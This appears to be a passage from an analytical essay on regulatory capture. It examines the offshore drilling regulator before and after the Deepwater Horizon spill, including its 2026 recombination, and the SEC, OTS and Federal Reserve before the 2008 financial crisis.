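Carrigan argues that commentators have paid too much attention to the agency's relations with industry and too little to what Congress, presidents and the public asked of it. He examined the congressional hearings at which its staff testified and found that 22 dealt substantially with offshore regulation from 1982 through 1995, but only one did from 1996 through 2009, and it was mostly about drilling on land. In the later period, exploration and leasing came up almost two and a half times as often as regulation and the environment.

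Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), also had other priorities. From 1986 through 2009 it issued 34 reports on the agency's revenue collection, seven on its management of offshore energy and eight on both. Every law on the subject that Congress passed between 1995 and 2009 aimed mainly to encourage offshore exploration or collect more revenue. A 1995 law, for instance, waived royalties on new deepwater leases in much of the Gulf, and record lease sales followed. Presidents Bush and Obama both moved to open more of the seabed to drilling.

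Public opinion had moved the same way. In 1990, Americans told Gallup by almost four to one that protecting the environment should come before economic growth. By early 2010, those who put growth first led by 15 percentage points. Gallup also asked whether protecting the environment should come before energy production. The environment led by 16 points in 2001, but by March 2010 energy led by seven.

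Even the agency's friendly approach to the industry was something many people outside the industry had asked for. In the 1990s, President Clinton's program to "reinvent" government encouraged regulators to cooperate with companies. A committee that included environmental groups, coastal states and oil companies recommended running the offshore program by consensus.

Carrigan also disputes the popular theory that the MMS neglected safety because it profited from drilling. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* summarizes his argument. The revenue staff worked in Colorado and the regulators near the Gulf, and the two groups had trouble even sharing production data. He suggests that, if anything, the regulators hindered the revenue collectors.

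This is a good answer to anyone who blames the royalty collectors, but it doesn't show that the agency was free of conflicting goals. Carrigan himself says that the people who leased the seabed and the people who regulated drilling belonged to one tightly knit program. The National Commission concluded that combining the two tasks "led inevitably to internal tensions and a confusion of goals" and left the agency more open to outside pressure (quoted in Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*). The commissioners also thought that the pursuit of revenue had come to dominate the offshore program, and that the agency lacked the money and technical expertise to keep up with deepwater drilling. An agency can have all of these problems without intending to serve the industry.

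A more serious objection to Carrigan is that the industry may have shaped the political demands he describes. He accepts that oil companies supported the push for more production. *Why Agencies Fail*, an essay on a Middlebury College site, argues that the MMS was doing what Gulf-state members of Congress expected when it sped up permits. If the companies' lobbying and campaign money created that expectation, the industry could have captured the policy through Congress, much as the railroads won their antitrust exemption.

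But Gulf politicians had other reasons to want drilling. The National Commission emphasized that the industry gave the region thousands of jobs and essential public revenue. A representative from Louisiana might well have favored faster permits without any lobbying. Lobbying alone also does not easily explain the national polls, because support for growth rose together with worries about the economy and energy costs. To show that the industry caused the shift, a critic would need evidence that members of Congress changed their positions in response to the industry, which the hearing counts and polls cannot provide.

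Whoever influenced Congress, Carrigan's argument has another gap, because people can want more drilling without wanting less safety. Gallup asked people to choose between energy and the environment, but not whether companies should test blowout preventers less often. Many of those who chose energy probably assumed that drilling was safe. Less than three weeks before the explosion, Obama said, "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills." The record seemed to support him, since companies had spilled less than a third as much in the previous 35 years as in the decade before that. But much of that record came from shallower water, and the MMS had more reason than the public to doubt that it would hold in deep water. Political demand can explain why the MMS leased so much seabed and had so few inspectors, but it does not explain well why an engineer did not ask for evidence that the rules already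 required.

### The breakup and the 2026 merger

In May 2010, a month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the MMS split into three. The revenue division became a separate office that October. A year later, the rest became the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which handled safety. Bromwich wanted money for 200 more inspectors, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010).

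Carrigan considers the breakup largely symbolic. The revenue division had already worked on its own for 28 years. The two offshore bureaus kept the same computer system and shared a building in New Orleans, and officials identified 49 ways in which they would still depend on each other. One official told the GAO that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle a question. In 2012, the GAO found that Interior still had limited ability to evaluate risk and struggled to hire, train and keep staff. Ten years after the spill, a BSEE employee told E&E News that they had never seen anything "this broken" (*'Broken' Interior agency struggles 10 years after Gulf spill*).

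Walter Cruickshank, a former acting director of BOEM who spent more than 40 years with the offshore regulators, told Northey and Stevenson that the split put a safety official in regular meetings with the department's leaders. Before then, safety had mostly come up after an accident.

Carrigan saw an advantage in a reform that changed so little, because the government could easily reverse it once public alarm had faded. The government did so in 2026. Interior announced in April that it would recombine BOEM and BSEE, and on July 10 Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating the Marine Minerals Administration. The new agency again combines leasing and safety, the arrangement that had worried the National Commission, though the revenue office stays separate.

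The order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, gives efficiency as the main reason. It says the two bureaus had duplicated each other's leadership, computer systems and support staff, and that coordinating them was a burden. It adds that the safety rules written since 2010 remain in force, and that reviews of the spill blamed failures by companies and not the organization of the MMS. The last point is only partly right, because the National Commission blamed the companies first but also called for fundamental reform of the regulators' structure to protect their political autonomy.

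Opponents fear that leasing will again take priority over safety. On July 8, senior Democrats in Congress asked the GAO to investigate whether Interior was "collapsing the firewall" between the two (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Former investigators of the spill have also warned against the merger (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Cruickshank is less worried. He thinks a single agency can prioritize safety if its leaders want to, though separate bureaus made that easier.

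The loss of staff is harder to dismiss. The two bureaus had 1,500 full-time employees under President Biden and about 1,000 in 2026, and the Trump administration has proposed cutting that to 874. In the fall of 2025, the top offshore safety regulator in Alaska wrote in a public comment that cuts had left his office "below sustainable levels". After the news media reported his comment, the administration put him on leave. But Cruickshank notes that the agency could reassign staff who had worked on wind power, and that new leases create little work until companies decide to drill.

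James Noe, a lawyer who lobbies for offshore energy companies, told Northey and Stevenson that the industry had not asked for the merger and that the idea had been around since 2011. He has an obvious interest in saying so. In the same article, a lobbyist for a seabed-mining company said the mining industry had pushed for simpler permitting and clearer lines of authority. This is some evidence of industry pressure, though not from oil companies.

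In July the new agency released a proposed notice for its first sale of seabed leases for critical minerals, as Schuler (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale*. In August it offered oil companies more than 81 million acres in the Gulf, but they bid on only about 0.4% of the area, according to MarineLink's *81m Acres Opened in Gulf of America Lease Sale* (2026). The same month, the Interior Department proposed to ease safety requirements for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, the second such attempt by a Trump administration, as Anchondo (2026) reports in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*.

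### How far the evidence meets the three tests

The public interest is easier to define here than in the railroad cases. Americans disagreed about how much to drill, but hardly anyone wanted blowouts. Before 2010, the MMS already had reason to doubt the equipment that was supposed to stop them. Its precautions should be judged by whether stronger ones were worth their cost, given what people knew then. Safety management systems probably were, since the industry's own association recommended them.

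The shift toward industry is less clear. Halving the tests of blowout preventers clearly favored the industry, but whether it made drilling more dangerous is uncertain. The MMS moved too slowly toward a stricter rule on safety management systems, but it did not abandon the effort. The shortage of inspectors developed as drilling moved into deeper water and the agency failed to keep up. Carpenter and Moss would call that drift rather than capture, unless the industry had worked to keep the agency small.

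The industry's actions are well documented only for particular rules. BP and others resisted mandatory safety plans, and the MMS proposed the weaker version that some commenters had said they could accept. This is plausible evidence of corrosive capture, probably of the weak kind, since some safety regulation remained. The gifts in Lake Charles show that some inspectors were compromised, but not that the industry used the gifts to change policy. No evidence links industry pressure to the most damaging decision about Macondo, the quick approval of BP's plan to seal the well.

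Most of the agency's failure therefore seems to have resulted from too few inspectors, too little expertise and political leaders who cared more about production and revenue. If that is right, losing a third of the offshore staff may do more harm to safety than putting the two bureaus back together.

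## The SEC and other financial supervisors before the 2008 crisis

Before 2004, nobody in Washington effectively supervised a Wall Street investment bank as a whole. A firm like Lehman Brothers was a holding company that might own a thousand subsidiaries. The SEC had authority only over its broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities for customers and for the firm itself. The Federal Reserve supervised companies that owned commercial banks. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised thrifts, savings institutions that mainly make home loans, and their parent companies. A few investment banks came under the OTS because they owned thrifts, but Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets from 2006 to 2009, said of the OTS that they "weren't really in the game". He described the system in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History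 Project Interview* (2021).

The investment banks had no supervisor for the whole group, which became a problem when the European Union began to require foreign financial groups to have one. Without one, the banks would have had to wall off their European businesses, which would have been costly. They could have bought a small bank and come under the Federal Reserve, but Sirri says they did not want that.

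### The 2004 program

In April 2004 the SEC voted to create the Consolidated Supervised Entity program, a voluntary program for large investment banks. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined. They let the SEC examine their holding companies, which it otherwise had no legal power to do. They were expected to hold capital of at least 10% of their risk-weighted assets, and enough cash and easily sold securities to last a year without unsecured loans. In return, their broker-dealers could use the firms' own mathematical models to calculate their capital.

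The banks had pressed for the change. *2004 SEC Vote that Changed Net Capital Rule*, a law firm's summary of a New York Times article, describes their "urgent request" for an exemption that would free money their broker-dealers held against losses. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) confirms that they joined the program partly for the better capital treatment and partly to meet European requirements. By joining, they also accepted scrutiny that no American law required.

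The SEC assigned only about 20 people to supervise the firms. About 13 monitored them, in teams of three per firm, and another seven carried out inspections. Sirri contrasts the OTS's approach with the Federal Reserve's, whose examiners "kind of live at the bank". The SEC had too few people to work that way.

### What the SEC knew about Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five firms and had invested heavily in mortgage securities. Two hedge funds it managed collapsed in June 2007. In the week of March 10, 2008, its lenders refused to renew even loans backed by good collateral, and by that Sunday it had agreed to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase, with help from the Federal Reserve.

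The inspector general's audit, published that September, found that SEC staff had seen many of Bear Stearns's weaknesses. Before the firm joined the program, they knew that its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and had exceeded its internal limits. They also knew that it had borrowed heavily, with assets of about 33 times its equity, and that its risk managers were short-staffed, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgage securities and worked so close to the traders that their independence was in doubt. The staff did not make the firm reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing, and they missed chances to push it to improve its risk management. The SEC had also admitted four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, to the program before it finished inspecting them.

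Yet by its own figures, Bear Stearns met the program's capital and liquidity requirements until it collapsed. In early March 2008 it had $21 billion in liquid assets, more than four times the $5 billion it needed. The inspector general concluded that the requirements might have been inadequate, but said the audit did not show a direct connection between the SEC's poor oversight and the firm's collapse.

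Supervisors may fail to act on a danger they see because they have been captured or because they feel unable to act. Albert Kyle, a finance professor who assisted the audit, found no sign that the SEC had pressed Bear Stearns to raise more capital before March 2008. The staff behaved as if they had no mandate to do so while the firm's capital ratio was above 10%. Under the international standards behind the program, however, supervisors should expect banks to hold more than the minimum capital and should intervene early.

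The staff may also have misjudged the risk. Sirri told a Senate subcommittee in 2009 that supervisors "simply did not anticipate" a run on a well-capitalized securities firm, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC What Wasn't Working and Why* (2009). The SEC's liquidity test assumed that a firm could always borrow against good collateral. Bear Stearns was less sure, and from November 2006 it tried to get lenders to commit to loans in advance and tested whether it could survive 60 days without counting on new secured loans. The firm was thus more cautious than its supervisor, whereas a captured supervisor might be expected to adopt the firm's view of its risks.

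### Whether the 2004 rule lifted a debt limit

The best-known charge against the SEC is that its 2004 rule removed a limit on investment banks' debt of 12 times capital, and that their borrowing then rose to more than 30 times capital. Andrew Lo's *Reading About the Financial Crisis* (2012) traces this charge to an August 2008 article by Lee Pickard, who had headed the SEC's market regulation division in the 1970s and helped draft the original rule. The New York Times ran a version of it that October, and prominent economists, including Alan Blinder and Joseph Stiglitz, repeated it.

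The SEC's net capital rule limited a broker-dealer's debt to 15 times its net capital, counting only unsecured debt, and required the firm to warn the SEC at 12 times. Large broker-dealers used a different test that the rule also allowed, which required net capital of at least 2% of what their customers owed them. To calculate net capital, a broker-dealer starts with its equity and subtracts assets it could not sell quickly, then subtracts "haircuts", percentages of the value of its securities that allow for possible losses.

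Suppose a broker-dealer has assets of $200 billion and equity of $8 billion, so its assets are 25 times its equity. Its customers owe it $50 billion, so it needs net capital of $1 billion. To calculate its net capital, it subtracts from its equity $2 billion for assets that are hard to sell and $2 billion in haircuts. That leaves net capital of $4 billion, four times what it needs.

Its parent company also owns other businesses, with assets of $160 billion and equity of $4 billion. The group has assets of $360 billion and equity of $12 billion, a ratio of 30 to 1. If one of the other businesses borrows $120 billion to buy mortgage securities, the group's ratio rises to 40 to 1, but the broker-dealer's net capital does not change. A ratio of 30 or 40 to 1 at a holding company therefore does not show that its broker-dealer broke a limit, or that the SEC had lifted one.

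Sirri made this case in a speech in April 2009, which Lo quotes at length. The SEC "did not undo any leverage restrictions in 2004", he said, and it had never limited the holding companies' debt in the first place. GAO's *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009) agrees that neither the broker-dealers nor their parents had faced an explicit cap on total debt, before or after the program began. It also gives the ratio of assets to equity at four of the five holding companies:

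| Fiscal year | Goldman Sachs | Morgan Stanley | Lehman Brothers | Merrill Lynch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 34.5 | 22.5 | 28.4 | 30.9 |
| 2003 | 18.7 | 24.2 | 23.7 | 17.2 |
| 2006 | 23.4 | 31.7 | 26.2 | 21.6 |
| 2007 | 26.2 | 33.4 | 30.7 | 31.9 |

The GAO pointed out that three of the four firms had higher ratios in 1998 than in 2006. Lo uses this comparison to show how easily experts accept a false story that fits what they already believe. The figures do show that firms could reach ratios of 30 to 1 under the old rule. But the comparison depends on the choice of 2006. By 2007, three of the four firms had passed their 1998 levels, and all four had higher ratios than in 2003, the last full year before the change.

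Kwak, in *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?*, accepts that the SEC did not raise any permitted ratio, but objects that it changed how firms calculated their net capital. The SEC expected the new models to cut the deductions for risk by about 40%. In the example, the deductions would fall from $2 billion to $1.2 billion, and net capital would rise by $800 million although the broker-dealer was no safer. The parent could move that $800 million to another business and borrow against it. If that business bought $24 billion of assets with borrowed money, the group's leverage ratio would rise from 30 to 32.

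We don't know how much the lower haircuts led broker-dealers to take bigger positions. SEC staff told the GAO that the firms generally had not used them that way. Officials at one firm said that its haircuts had fallen but that market conditions and business opportunities had probably driven its later borrowing. Both groups had reason to play down the rule's effect, but Kwak, who did not, also thinks it may have been small. He adds that the return to 1998 levels is hardly reassuring, since the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed that year.

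The SEC loosened a capital rule in a way the banks wanted, as the popular story says, but that story is wrong about the debt limit. It is still unknown whether loosening the rule made the crisis worse.

### The revolving door

Many SEC lawyers leave for law firms that defend companies against the SEC. While still at the SEC, they might go easy on those companies to please a future employer, or they might be tougher to show their skill. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tested both possibilities on 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of misleading accounting from 1990 through 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The paper measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

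SEC lawyers who left for law firms were about as tough as the rest, except that they won larger damages in cases that involved damages. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC were tougher. To measure how often, the researchers counted the cases in their sample that each lawyer's future firm had defended. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile, or about one more case, was associated with 28% higher damages. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. No lawyer in the sample joined a firm that he had faced in one of these cases.

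There were also some signs of leniency. The link between a lawyer's future firm and criminal proceedings was weaker for lawyers based in Washington, who had more access to senior officials. Defense firms that had hired more former SEC lawyers got lower damages for their clients, though they did no better on the other two measures.

The study's main weakness is that it covers only what happens after the SEC has decided to sue. A lawyer who wanted to help a company could do much more by dropping the case before then, and the SEC does not publish a list of the cases it drops. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, considers the study too limited for meaningful conclusions. That seems too harsh, because the results are evidence against the simple claim that lawyers who plan to leave are generally soft in court. But the study provides no evidence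 about the officials who wrote the 2004 rule or monitored Bear Stearns.

The Project On Government Oversight, the watchdog group that also criticized the MMS, relied instead on individual cases, including Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2010 that the head of enforcement in the agency's Fort Worth office had helped block investigations of Stanford and had later tried three times to represent him as a private lawyer. deHaan and colleagues acknowledge that their averages cannot rule out favoritism in cases like these.

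Another failure involved Bear Stearns. Senator Charles Grassley had asked the inspector general why the SEC dropped an enforcement case against the firm over its valuation of securities for a Puerto Rican bank. In a report issued days after the audit, the inspector general faulted the SEC's Miami office for not pursuing the case vigorously. Both failures predate the crisis and are more troubling than the averages. But neither involved the staff who supervised the investment banks' capital, and a weak enforcement effort does not by itself show that the firm caused it.

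In a newer study, *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found that federal salaries cluster just below the level at which restrictions on later employment begin. Some officials apparently give up pay to avoid those restrictions. This makes it more believable that outside jobs are an incentive for regulators, but the study covers regulators across the government and cannot show what happened at the SEC before 2008.

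### The thrift supervisor and the Federal Reserve

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had a more direct reason to please the firms it supervised, because their fees funded it. A lender that disliked its supervisor could also change its charter and pay a different agency. Countrywide, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, moved its bank to the OTS in March 2007.

Washington Mutual was the largest thrift that the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised, and it supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2011 that OTS examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there from 2004 to 2008. The agency's leaders did not force the bank to fix its lending, and they obstructed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insured the bank's deposits and wanted to examine its loans more closely. In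 an email, the OTS's director called Washington Mutual "my largest constituent". The OTS gave the bank the second-best of five overall ratings until February 2008. That September, Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history.

This is stronger evidence than the Bear Stearns audit. The OTS had clear legal authority over the thrift and its examiners had done their work, so neither a gap in the law nor ignorance explains why it held back. It might still have believed the bank's promises to improve, or feared that a public clash would frighten depositors. The subcommittee's findings show that the OTS deferred to Washington Mutual, but not that the bank threatened to leave or used its fees to bargain.

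The OTS also protected thrifts from state lending laws. In 1996 it declared that federal rules overrode these laws for the thrifts it supervised, and in 2003 it applied this position to new laws against predatory lending in Georgia, New York and other states. A respectable argument for this was that a national lender might struggle to follow 50 sets of rules, but the OTS did not replace the states' protections with equally strong ones of its own. At a press event in 2003, its director posed with a chainsaw over a stack of regulations, next to bank lobbyists with garden shears.

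The Federal Reserve was also reluctant to regulate mortgages, though it did not depend on lenders' fees. In 1994 Congress gave it the power to ban unfair and deceptive mortgage lending, including by companies it did not otherwise supervise. The Fed used that power narrowly until July 2008, when it issued broad rules for high-cost loans. Edward Gramlich, one of its governors, had privately urged its chairman, Alan Greenspan, to send examiners into the lending companies that banks owned. Greenspan opposed the idea. He had long argued that lenders' self-interest would restrain them, and in October 2008 he told Congress he was in "shocked disbelief" that it had not.

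Two agencies with different funding sources both tolerated bad mortgage lending, which suggests that fees were not the whole explanation. The leaders of both agencies distrusted regulation.

### Cultural capture or sincere belief

Kwak's theory of cultural capture, in which regulators come to share the industry's outlook, is one possible explanation for that distrust. The theory suits finance better than most fields because the questions are technical, the firms employ many of the experts, and successful bankers have high status. An official who cannot easily judge a risk model may rely on the people who built it, especially if they are widely admired.

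Some of what Sirri told the Yale Program on Financial Stability fits this account. He recalled that when he arrived in 2006, the biggest concern was that too much regulation in the United States was driving companies to sell their shares elsewhere. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, had wanted an economist in the job because he thought a purely legal approach to markets could be excessive. The division dropped the word "regulation" from its name, though Sirri denies that the SEC leaned toward deregulation.

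But people outside the industry held these views too. In a 2007 report commissioned by New York's mayor and one of its senators, the consulting firm McKinsey argued that American capital rules put the country's firms at a disadvantage. Politicians may have feared job losses, as Gulf politicians did when they supported drilling. Economists who distrusted regulation had come to do so through decades of academic argument, some of it about the ICC. To show that cultural capture changed a decision, a critic would need to find that officials with closer ties to bankers were more lenient than colleagues with similar beliefs and duties. Nobody appears to have done this for the SEC's 2004 rule or its supervision of Bear Stearns.

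Gaps in the law, rather than capture, explain some of the failure. *Financial Bubbles, Crashes, and Reform*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, argues that no agency had effective jurisdiction over the packaging of subprime mortgages into securities, because independent brokers often arranged the loans and firms sold the securities in private or overseas offerings. Sirri says that the SEC "couldn't have stopped" the investment banks from borrowing at the holding company level, since they had joined its program voluntarily. That is legally correct, but it understates the SEC's bargaining power. The firms needed a supervisor to do business in Europe and did not want it to be the Federal Reserve. The SEC could have threatened to end the arrangement, or at least asked Bear Stearns to raise capital and seen whether it refused.

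Congress created the gaps, so lobbying may partly explain them. But that would be an argument about the capture of Congress, and it would need its own evidence.

Complexity also matters. The GAO found that many financial institutions' models had badly underestimated their risks, which left some with too little capital even though large firms generally held more than the rules required. It seems likely that the firms and the SEC both trusted the models too much and that the SEC had too few people to challenge them. The firms lost their own money on these mistakes, so it is hard to believe that they fully understood the danger and merely persuaded the SEC to ignore it.

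### How far each supervisor meets the three tests

The SEC's own program defined the public interest as spotting weaknesses at the investment banks and acting quickly before those weaknesses endangered the financial system. The SEC failed to do this at Bear Stearns, but that failure alone does not show a shift toward industry. The 2004 rule loosened the calculation of capital for broker-dealers, but it also brought holding companies under supervision that had barely existed before. The banks asked for the looser calculation, which is good evidence of industry action. Nobody has shown that they also persuaded the staff to leave Bear Stearns alone, or that the rule as a whole left the public worse off. There is a plausible case for weak corrosive capture in the writing of the rule, but little case for it in the supervision that followed.

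The OTS comes closer to capture. Its examiners had defined the public interest by listing what Washington Mutual needed to fix, and its leaders repeatedly put the bank's wishes ahead of that list. They also removed state protections for borrowers. Both actions clearly favored the thrifts over the public interest. It is doubtful whether the industry acted to bring this about. Countrywide's move showed that a large lender could choose its supervisor, and OTS officials knew that fees from the thrifts funded the agency. But such an incentive can work without anyone lobbying or making a threat, and Carpenter and Moss require more than an incentive. The OTS is a probable case of corrosive capture, and evidence of what Washington Mutual's executives asked for and got in return would prove it.
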